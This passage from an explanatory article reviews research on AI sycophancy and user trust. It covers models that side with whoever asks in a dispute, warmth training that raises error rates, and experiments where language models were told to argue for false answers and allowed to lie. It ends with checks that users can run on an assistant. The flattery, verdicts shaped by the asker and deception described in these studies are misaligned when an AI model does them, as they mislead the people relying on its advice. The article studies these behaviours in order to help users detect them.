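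Telling people that a reply came from an AI reduced their trust in it but not its influence on them. A friendlier style did not change how strongly they felt they were in the right.

These experiments had no neutral adviser for comparison. In the live chats, the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified, whatever the user had done. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from the disapproving model talking people into apologies they didn't owe. The researchers acknowledge the missing neutral condition, and say that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval.

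Stanford reports that participants called both kinds of AI objective at the same rate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, are more exact. When participants gave their impressions in their own words, terms such as "objective", "fair" and "honest assessment" came up about equally often for both models. This is weaker evidence than a rating from every participant, because someone can find a model objective without mentioning it. But the result is more troubling because the researchers had fixed both models' verdicts in the live chats before anyone told a story, so neither model was objective. In the experiment that varied the supposed source of the reply, sycophancy also had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

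### Flattery and agreement

People do notice some sycophancy, and an experiment by Sun and Wang, presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, helps explain which kind. Sun and Wang distinguish a model's manner, which can be complimentary or neutral, from its stance, which can adapt to the user's opinion or stay the same. In their experiment, 224 people each discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The adapting versions began with a balanced overview, then argued only for the user's side once the user's opinion was clear. The others kept giving arguments for and against.

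Participants rated how authentic the model seemed from 1 to 7, answering questions such as whether it was pretending in order to please its users. The last column shows how many participants kept or strengthened their original opinion.

| Manner | Stance | Authenticity | Opinion kept or strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | Both sides | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Complimentary | Adapts to user | 3.55 | 67.9% |
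| Neutral | Both sides | 3.71 | 57.1% |
| Neutral | Adapts to user | 4.09 | 72.9% |

Adapting to the user made the complimentary model seem less authentic, and 26 people who talked to that version wrote sceptical comments, one of them calling it a "yes man". But the neutral model seemed more authentic when it dropped half the arguments to suit the user, and about as authentic as the complimentary model that kept them. One participant who used this neutral, adapted version noticed that it agreed with him and concluded that he had been making good points.

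Trust changed with authenticity, but only through an indirect statistical path, and the effects were small. The interaction explained about 2% of the variation in authenticity. Participants also rated the complimentary models only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones, at 4.97 against 4.81. The last column is weak evidence at best, because opinions did not change significantly overall and the average change was slightly larger with the models that gave both sides. Still, the experiment gives a reason to worry more about quiet agreement than about gushing praise, which people can see. The flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was obvious, and the company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". A developer that only cut the compliments could leave users with a model whose agreement is harder to notice.

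### Warmer models make more mistakes

Warmth can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies to be warmer while keeping their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the original and warm versions of each model on factual and medical questions.

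The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and by 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average in the main analysis is 7.43. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models answer that coughing does not stop a heart attack, while a warm one might call it "an interesting response".

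The increase was largest when people were most likely to want comfort. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and 12.1 points when the message contained both a wrong belief and an emotion.

A wrong answer to a plain question may only mean that the warm model has become less accurate. If the model answers correctly when asked neutrally but then agrees with a sad user who has it wrong, that is evidence of dishonesty. The averages can't show how many errors were like this, though the wider gap when users stated a wrong belief suggests that some were.

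Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so training by itself didn't cause the increase in errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but errors still rose by 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Except for the smallest model, their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those tests could miss the problem. Commercial training is more elaborate, and the researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm has the same effect. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

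Users might reasonably take warmth as a sign that an adviser means well. In these models, warmth came with more errors, and a user who sees only the warm version has nothing to compare it with.

### One dispute, told by each party

Suppose the shop's roof leaks on a Saturday. The tenant rings the landlord twice and gets no reply. She pays a roofer $900 and takes it off her next rent without telling the landlord, although clause 31 of the lease requires her to pay for roof repairs. The landlord tapes a letter about the unpaid rent to the shop door, where her customers read it. That evening both of them tell an assistant all these facts and ask who was in the wrong.

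| Who asks | Sycophantic answer | Even-handed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Deducting the cost, while informal, was a proportionate response to an urgent problem and an unreachable landlord. The public letter was an unnecessary escalation. | You owe the $900, because the lease makes the repair your expense, and you should have told him before deducting it. He should have returned your calls and raised the debt privately. |
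| Landlord | The letter, while direct, was a proportionate response to a tenant who withheld rent she owed. Missing two calls at a weekend is understandable. | She owes you the $900, because the lease makes the repair her expense, and she should have told you before deducting it. You should have returned her calls and raised the debt privately. |

Anyone who reads both sycophantic answers can see the fault, because one treats the deduction as reasonable and the other treats it as a wrong that justified the letter. But the tenant reads only the answer to her own question, which is calm, specific and free of compliments. Its mild criticism, "while informal", makes it sound balanced. The landlord's answer looks just as fair to him. The even-handed answer gives the tenant no better evidence of its honesty, because as far as she can tell, it could come from a system that favours landlords.

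Researchers can see both answers because they write both questions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 60 disputes, each told from both sides with the same facts, and measures whether a model's support for a position changes when the opinion is "mine" instead of "theirs". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often models clear both parties of blame across 1,591 pairs of posts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats siding with both opponents as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgments. That is slightly overstated, since two people can fall out without either being at fault. The judgments are certain to be inconsistent only when the two answers judge the same act differently, as they do with the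 $900.

Keeping the facts the same makes the comparison fair to the model. In real life, the tenant might leave out clause 31 and the landlord might leave out the missed calls, and an assistant could then honestly give them different answers. Its only fault would be treating one side's story as established. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, found that models accepted the client's account as the premise and then used real legal knowledge to support it. A client would find such advice especially hard to fault because the law in it may be correct.

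*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) presents models with the same conduct twice, once as a third person's and once as the user's own. In one example, the model calls the third person's conduct unethical and a breach of duty, but judges it less harshly when the user claims it. The two sets of judgments differed systematically across seven models.

### When agreement is right

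There is a serious case for affirming answers. People often ask for advice when they are upset and already blame themselves, and some have done nothing wrong. An assistant that found fault with everyone, like the disapproving model in the live chats, would fail them badly. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people also felt less irritation and resistance towards the models that adapted to them, and one participant saw nothing wrong with an AI adjusting to a user who has credible arguments. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) argues that in moral dilemmas, where several answers are defensible, a model that changes its position may be updating on what the user has said, so researchers shouldn't count every change as giving in.

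The evidence that people benefit from being agreed with is weaker than the evidence that they like it. In both sets of experiments, participants gave their views right after the conversation, when a pleasant answer and a useful one can feel the same. The results don't show whether the affirmed participants were better off a month later.

Agreement is also often correct, simply because users are often right. Suppose the tenant is right about her lease 80% of the time. An assistant that always agrees with her will be right 80% of the time too, but hearing it agree leaves her chance of being right at 80%. Suppose another assistant agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. When it agrees, the chance that she is right is

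(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.76 / 0.82 ≈ 93%.

This second assistant still mostly agrees with her, but its agreement is some evidence that she is right, because it would often have withheld it if she had been wrong.

The same reasoning separates support from misleading agreement. Support responds to the person's situation and feelings without needing to change the verdict. Agreement misleads when the verdict depends on who is asking or what they hope to hear, or when the assistant withholds the other side of the story to protect their mood. An assistant can tell the tenant that a leak on a Saturday with nobody answering the phone is miserable and that she was sensible to call a roofer quickly, and still tell her that she owes her landlord $900.

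## How users learn whether to trust a system

The tenant can learn little about whether to trust the assistant from a single answer, and even less from its agreement with her. But she will ask it hundreds of questions during her lease, and people often learn whom to trust through repeated experience. Someone who has used the same roofer for ten years can know that his repairs hold without understanding roofing. Similarly, we might expect users of an unreliable assistant to eventually notice that it is unreliable and rely on it less.

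To learn whether to trust a system, users need ground-truth feedback, which is information from outside the system that shows whether its answer was right. The user has to discover an error, discover it soon, and be able to trace it to the assistant. A bad spreadsheet formula usually meets all three conditions, because the total looks absurd within a minute and the tenant can see which cell it came from. The error in the lease summary took much longer to discover, because the roof didn't leak for four years. By then the company had probably replaced the model several times.

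Much of what an assistant provides is a credence good, so feedback this clear may be rare. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people also mostly ask about things they don't already know, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice. Even when users see a result, it may depend on much besides the advice. If the tenant follows the assistant's marketing plan and sales fall in a wet November, she can't tell whether the plan or the rain caused the drop.

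### How much five good answers prove

Even with perfect feedback, learning is slow when errors are uncommon. Suppose the tenant wants an assistant for questions about her accounts, and she has one of two tools that look identical to her. The better tool gets 5% of such questions wrong and the worse one 15%. She starts at even odds on which one she has. She takes five of her tool's answers to her accountant, who finds no errors.

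The better tool gets through five answers without an error 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and the worse one 44% of the time (0.85⁵). The chance that she has the better tool is now

0.77 / (0.77 + 0.44) ≈ 64%.

Five correct answers out of five raise the chance that the accountant has the better tool only from 50% to 64%, even though a perfect score feels like a good record. She would need 27 correct answers in a row to be 95% sure, and even the better tool would get that many right in a row only a quarter of the time. The worse tool is three times as likely to make a mistake, so one mistake cancels about ten correct answers. If she had found one error among the five, the chance would have dropped to 34%.

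This calculation flatters her, because it assumes that she knows the two error rates and only has to work out which one applies. Suppose instead that she has both tools, knows neither rate, and wants to find out whether they differ. Statisticians usually plan such a comparison to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, while accepting a 5% risk of declaring two equally good tools different. The number of checked answers she needs from each tool is

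*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 140.

Here 0.10 is the average of the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Few people will have an accountant check 280 answers. If the user instead checks them herself and notices only one error in three, she observes error rates of 1.7% and 5% and needs about 450 answers from each.

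To judge whether to trust an AI tool, a shop owner has to check answers that resemble the ones she will rely on later. If she checks only the easy questions, or only the answers that look odd, she will misjudge how reliable the tool is. A tool that writes flawless letters to suppliers may still be poor at tax, so she can learn little from forty good letters about whether it will get the deduction for her shop fittings right.

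### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

Those two tools differ by ten percentage points. Jones and colleagues gave people a much easier problem, with advisers that had been right every time, half the time or never.

Participants first answered thirty questions, each with two options, and rated their confidence. Half the questions were about physics. One was whether the water level in a pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it goes down). Participants then discussed five of their answers with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie.

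The first four conversations established the adviser's record. In each, the adviser could agree or disagree with the participant, and the researchers balanced agreement and disagreement so that nobody could judge the adviser by how often it agreed. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many participants ended up with the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

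| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students, unsure of their fifth answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: students, unsure of their fifth answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students, sure of their fifth answer and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: students, sure of their fifth answer and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
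| 4: adults recruited online, mostly sure of their fifth answer | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people received feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it (the gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is not statistically significant). The first two experiments took place at different times, so the two groups of students might have differed. The third experiment removed that doubt by randomly assigning people to feedback or no feedback, and the pattern was the same.

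People didn't learn everything they could have from feedback. In the first experiment, 61% sided with an adviser after seeing it fail four times out of four. On a question with two options, an adviser with that record is quite useful, since one can pick the other option. Their choice is more understandable given how unsure they were. Their average confidence in the disputed answer was about 21%, and the researchers estimate that around 40% would have switched by chance, which is still lower than the 61% who sided with the adviser.

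A good record can also do harm. In the third experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always false, and participants were initially about 95% confident in the true one. Among those who had been told that the adviser's first four answers were right, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback. The researchers didn't test the difference between these two figures, but it makes sense that people would trust an adviser they had just seen succeed four times. Their inference was reasonable, even though a record can't show which answer will be false.

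Participants trusted the adviser from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and gain trust as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, participants who disagreed with the model on the first question took its answer 83% of the time. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%. That rise was not statistically significant, though one exploratory comparison that better accounted for how often the advice was true did find an increase. So experience seems to mainly reduce trust, and it can do that only when users notice errors.

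The conversation didn't seem to matter much for this learning. Some participants in the third experiment got only a one-line message naming the "correct answer". Far fewer people followed these hints, but with feedback they still followed a reliable source more than an unreliable one (25% against 6%, compared with 19% against 16% without feedback). People may just have learned how reliable the adviser's answers were, as they would with a weather app. The experiment gave no firm evidence that chatting built a special rapport with a reliable model.

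### Comparison with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from another participant instead of GPT-5. The researchers told these human advisers to argue for an assigned answer, as they had told GPT-5. Across all five questions, people settled on GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's answer 65% of the time. A clean record also helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. In the fifth conversation, people sided with GPT-5 90% of the time after it had given four correct answers and 55% of the time after two. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was not significant.

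The researchers hadn't told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, although 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly. The likelier explanation is what the human advisers wrote. Many had to defend a correct answer they didn't understand. Even when arguing for the truth, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One explained that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". Someone who reads that and then learns that the adviser was right may reasonably conclude that the adviser was lucky.

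This therefore compares a strong language model with a random stranger. It gives no reason to think the tenant would trust an assistant over her accountant, who can explain why a deduction is allowed and has a reputation to lose.

### Noticing a false claim without help

Users would need less feedback if they could tell during a conversation that a claim was false. Jones and colleagues found that people have a limited ability to do this. Across the conversations in which the truth of the claim was independent of the adviser's record, the models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. Nearly all of this difference came from people who were already confident in their answers. At 50% confidence, true claims were more persuasive by about one percentage point. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points, mostly because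 people who were both confident and right were hard to talk out of their answers.

That doesn't help much in ordinary use, since people tend to ask about things they are unsure of. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to truth. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, partly because the researchers had picked questions that trip people up. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability resisted the adviser no better than others, but those who said they enjoyed thinking hard did somewhat better.

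The advantage of true claims may also shrink as models improve. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones, and the difference fell just short of significance. A model defending a false answer sometimes exposes the falsehood by conceding. On the questions used in the fourth experiment, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it argued for a false answer, while GPT-5 never conceded. Among the advisers' tactics, flattery in the opening message had the clearest link with success, but nobody varied it at random, so it may not have caused the success.

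The most worrying result is that people often resisted a model's wrong answers without learning to distrust the model. In the third experiment, participants without feedback who disagreed with the model sided with it on the first four questions 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so they often sensed that something was off. Yet on the fifth question, those who had talked to the always-wrong adviser trusted it as much as the others trusted the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was bad. The tenant may likewise reject a strange remark about her deposit, suppose that she has misunderstood something, and go on to ask about subletting.

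### How far the experiments generalise

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, about 21 years old on average. The fourth used a broader group of adults but always gave feedback, so the failure without feedback has been shown only in those students. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5. The researchers chose hard questions, and students in a trial run got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and weren't allowed to look things up. All of this probably made them easier to sway than they would be with their own money at stake and a search engine available.

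Some features of the study, though, might have made the adviser's errors easier to notice than they would be in ordinary use. The instructions warned people that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, which is more warning than most users get in the middle of a conversation. The adviser was also wrong all four times, whereas an assistant that errs one time in ten gives users much less evidence that it is unreliable.

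The percentages in the table therefore aren't reliable estimates of how often people believe chatbots. The effect of feedback is more trustworthy, since it appeared whether persuasion was easy or hard and remained under random assignment. But five short conversations in one sitting can't show what happens over a year. A real user might gather many small hints from colleagues, news stories and things that go wrong, whereas the experiments offered only perfect feedback or none.

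### Telling a mistake from a deception

After the last conversation, participants in the first experiment rated the adviser on scales from 1 to 7. They had a good idea of how often it had been wrong, with average ratings of 3.0 for the always-right adviser, 4.6 for the mixed one and 5.6 for the always-wrong one. They were much worse at explaining why. For the always-wrong adviser, they rated it almost as likely that it had made errors (5.7) as that someone had instructed it to argue for incorrect answers (5.9). In fact, it gave all four wrong answers because it was instructed to, and the model could have answered correctly otherwise.

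An adviser that knew nothing and guessed between two options would have a one in sixteen chance of being wrong four times in a row, so four straight failures should have raised some suspicion. The mixed adviser's record gave no such clue, because two right and two wrong is the most likely result of guessing. Most real assistants also have mixed records. A user who keeps careful count can learn that an assistant is unreliable, but to learn whether it is dishonest, she needs to know what it answers when nothing pushes it towards the false claim.

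Jones and colleagues worry that people will mistake a system that is working against them for one that makes innocent errors. For example, a user may assume that a shopping assistant makes bad recommendations because it lacks information, when it is steering her towards products that make its owner money.

Research on human liars gives another reason to doubt that people can tell when they are being deceived. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. People correctly identified statements as lies or truths 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages from strangers. Each message lasted just under a minute, and the judges had no chance to check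 anything.

The 54% figure concerns lies told by people who knew the truth, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the rate at which people spot false statements by AI, which may be plain errors. In most of these studies, half the messages were lies. If instead only five of an assistant's 100 statements were false, a user who judged them as well as Bond and DePaulo's participants judged people would correctly suspect two of the false ones, but also about 37 of the 95 true ones.

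The tendency to believe probably does carry over to AI systems. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims and people who narrowly escaped fraud, explains that people generally presume truth until they notice something suspicious. This fits the high trust that Jones and colleagues found from the first conversation. Familiarity with a speaker may not help much. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who had already seen or heard a speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who hadn't, and studies with such exposure also tended to find more belief. Written text doesn't seem to be a handicap in itself, because judges did about as well with transcripts as with sound recordings. They did clearly worse only with silent video.

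The cues people look for in a human liar are useless with a chatbot and nearly useless with humans. *Deceptively simple* describes an earlier analysis of 158 behavioural cues, including vocal pitch and reply length. Even the cues that were linked to lying were linked too weakly to be of practical help. General suspicion doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a bias towards belief changes which errors people make but not how many. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who decides to trust them less will catch more false answers but also reject more true ones.

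### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A person who says "I don't know" has a reason to look for the answer, which is how an assistant's errors come to light. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice removes that reason. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions the model would get wrong, and its answers were nearly always incorrect.

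In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments added financial incentives for half the participants, who earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
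|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, AI on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, AI on request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid half of Study 3, people without AI answered 28% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and declined the rest. People with AI answered 11% correctly and 87% incorrectly. The AI led people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined, and some people must also have dropped an answer they would otherwise have got right. People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, the only study to measure confidence, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and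 75.9 for people with it.

Payment helped somewhat. When money was at stake, people who could request advice did so less often (in Study 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3) and got more answers right. In Studies 3 and 4, they also declined to answer more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign that it did. Payment and AI seemed to act separately, and the effect of AI was far larger. Under the payment rule in Study 3, the average person would lose about 3 cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

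This could have been sensible delegation, although the researchers argue that it can't have been because the advice was usually wrong. Participants didn't know that someone had picked the questions to make the AI fail, and a person whose experience is that chatbots mostly get film trivia right has good reason to take the answer. The three more advanced models the researchers checked all failed on the hardest question but frequently got the others right. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct, in which case doing so might do them little harm.

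Even so, a confidence of 76 out of 100 is high for an unverified answer about a turtle, and someone that sure is unlikely to look it up. If they don't, they won't discover the error, so it won't lower their trust in the assistant. The payment results suggest that people can withhold trust when they have something to lose, though ten cents is a small sum to draw conclusions from. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether the participants who overruled the AI had looked elsewhere first, so it isn't clear whether the money made people check the answers or only doubt them.

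## Checks users can run themselves

Users can test an assistant before a wrong answer causes problems, and many people say they do. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Users described asking about things they already knew, proposing deliberately bad ideas, pretending to be someone else, rewording their questions, and comparing the answers with other models, web searches and books.

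These posts are good evidence of what people try, but they can't show how often the checks succeed. Nobody recorded whether the answers were right, and someone whose check found nothing has less reason to post about it. The researchers also searched for words related to sycophancy, so they mostly found people who already had an opinion about it.

Some of these checks test accuracy by comparing an answer with a fact or a document. Others compare it with the same system's other answers, which comes closer to testing honesty.

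### Asking about something the user already knows

Suppose the tenant has rented a shop before and remembers that a clause in her old lease made her pay for a new boiler. She can give the assistant the old lease, ask for its main terms, wording the request as she would for the new lease, and see whether the boiler clause appears. This check can reveal an omission because she already knows what should be there. It works only if her request doesn't mention the boiler, since that would point the assistant to the clause.

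A user can also put a deliberate fault in a request and see whether the system points it out. One Reddit user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed weak business ideas as a test, and reported that it supported them regardless of merit. A failure like this is more informative than a pass, because the user can plant only faults she already recognizes, and the faults in her real plans are the ones she has missed.

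People may be too easily reassured when they check a chatbot and find no problems. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Across 551 conversations, participants mostly probed topics from their everyday use, and they often did not find the problems they expected. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before.

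Trust rose whether or not people had found problems. Some increase is reasonable for someone who expected problems and found none, but it is harder to justify for someone who did find them. The researchers think that people judged the chatbot by surface cues, particularly how well it performed and how useful it was. If so, a user testing an assistant may mainly be impressed by how well it writes. She can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would count as a failure. For the tenant, a summary that left out the boiler clause would be a failure, however good the rest of it was.

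### Asking again in a fresh conversation

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. To use this as a check, the tenant opens a new conversation, pastes in the lease again and repeats her question word for word. In the old conversation, the model would also have its first answer as input and might repeat it. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, she switches that feature off first.

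Asking the same question in several fresh conversations can reveal that an answer was close to a guess. Suppose an assistant gives the right notice period for a lease in 70% of conversations and the same wrong one in the other 30%. The chance that three answers all match is 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, so the user will see a disagreement 63% of the time and know to check the lease. But if the assistant misreads the clause the same way each time, the user will get three matching wrong answers. Repetition also won't reveal a clause that every summary leaves out.

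Contradictions can also appear within a single answer, where users can look for them just by reading it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the system claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half.

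People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. So contradictions made people more doubtful, but they still usually agreed with an answer that its own explanation disproved. However, the contradictions occurred in the explanations for only three of the twelve questions, and the researchers had not varied them at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

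In that set, a contradiction was a reliable sign of error, because none of the twelve explanations for correct answers contained one. But nine of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction either, so a reader who looked only for contradictions would have missed three quarters of the errors.

Users can also check an answer by following up on contradictions. In a smaller study by the same researchers, with 16 people, one participant wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT gave 2008 as the car's date and later gave 2006. The participant noticed, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and reached the correct answer.

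### Reversing the framing

To check for sycophancy, a user can ask the same question in two fresh conversations, changing only who is asking or which answer they seem to want. The tenant can describe her dispute with the landlord as if she were the landlord. If she has written a business plan, she can present it as one that a stranger has asked her to invest in. If the assistant calls her plan promising but finds it too risky when it is presented as the stranger's, its verdict depends on whose plan it is.

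People often change the question as well as whose plan it is. If the tenant asks "What do you think of my plan?" and then "What's wrong with this stranger's plan?", she will get more criticism the second time because she asked for it. Asking both times whether the shop would cover its rent in the first year would give her two verdicts to compare. She should ignore differences in tone.

A single reversal can also mislead because answers vary anyway. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often contradicted itself about dental care, car repairs and other topics, and concluded that it was trying to agree with the user. That may be right, but a system that was just guessing would contradict itself too. To tell the two apart, the user has to ask each version several times and see whether the answers shift consistently towards the person asking. (They may also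 shift because the company has replaced the model, which takes statistical tests to establish.)

Reversing the framing won't reveal a mistake that the assistant makes for everyone. If it mistakenly tells both the tenant and the landlord that landlords must always pay for roofs, they could take the matching answers as a sign that it is fair. They might be right, but both would be misinformed.

### Asking a second model

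Many people treat a second model as a second opinion. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each model is right on 80% of questions. Let *b* be the share of questions that both get wrong, and *c* the share of those on which they give the same wrong answer. Both are right on 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + *b* = 0.6 + *b* of the questions. When the two models agree, the chance that their shared answer is wrong is therefore

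*bc* / (*bc* + 0.6 + *b*).

Suppose two models each answer 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. If two wrong answers then match 10% of the time, a shared answer is wrong only 0.004 / 0.644 = 0.6% of the time, so agreement would nearly prove the answer right. But if both models tend to miss the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12% of them and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, a shared answer is wrong 0.072 / 0.792 = 9% of the time. That is still lower than one model's 20% error rate, but about fifteen times higher than in the independent case.

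The table gives the chance that a shared answer is wrong for these and some other values.

| How often two wrong answers coincide | Both err on 4% of questions (independent) | Both err on 12% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 42% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| 100% (yes-or-no questions) | 5.9% | 14.3% |

The last row matters because people ask many yes-or-no questions. If the tenant asks whether she may sublet the upstairs room, two wrong answers must match, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for a question about the exact deposit.

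Research has found that real models are much closer to the 9% case than to the 0.6% case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that hundreds of models gave to the same questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, where each question had four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. The 42% figure may be a better guide to open questions, which have many possible wrong answers.

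Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. On the leaderboard with four-option questions, after adjustment for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than other pairs when both were wrong. Accuracy made a bigger difference. The researchers estimated that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. Careful users are most likely to consult accurate models, which are also the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

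Better models make fewer mistakes, so two of them give the same wrong answer less often. If each model is right 95% of the time, both are wrong on 3% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 74% of those, then an answer they agree on is wrong about 2.3% of the time. That is still roughly half of each model's 5% error rate, so agreement helps only about as much as in the 9% case.

The other assumption behind the 9% figure is that models tend to fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, supports it. No model was right on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. If the errors had been independent, even models that were right only half the time would all have failed on about one question in 33,000. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 was right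 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. That comparison is a little unfair because weaker models could outvote the best one, but a user who polls several chatbots has the same problem. These results don't establish the 12% in the example, which will vary with the models and the subject.

Disagreement between the models is more useful. In the 9% case, the two models disagree on about 21% of questions, and the first model is wrong on 62% of those. The tenant would catch nearly two thirds of the first model's errors by looking up the answer to every question on which they disagree. She should ask the second model her original question without showing it the first answer. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model grade another's answers, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

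In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right three times and wrong three times. They could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Those who consulted more AI sources, including other chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, were more often right when the chatbot had been right, but the researchers found no significant improvement when it had been wrong.

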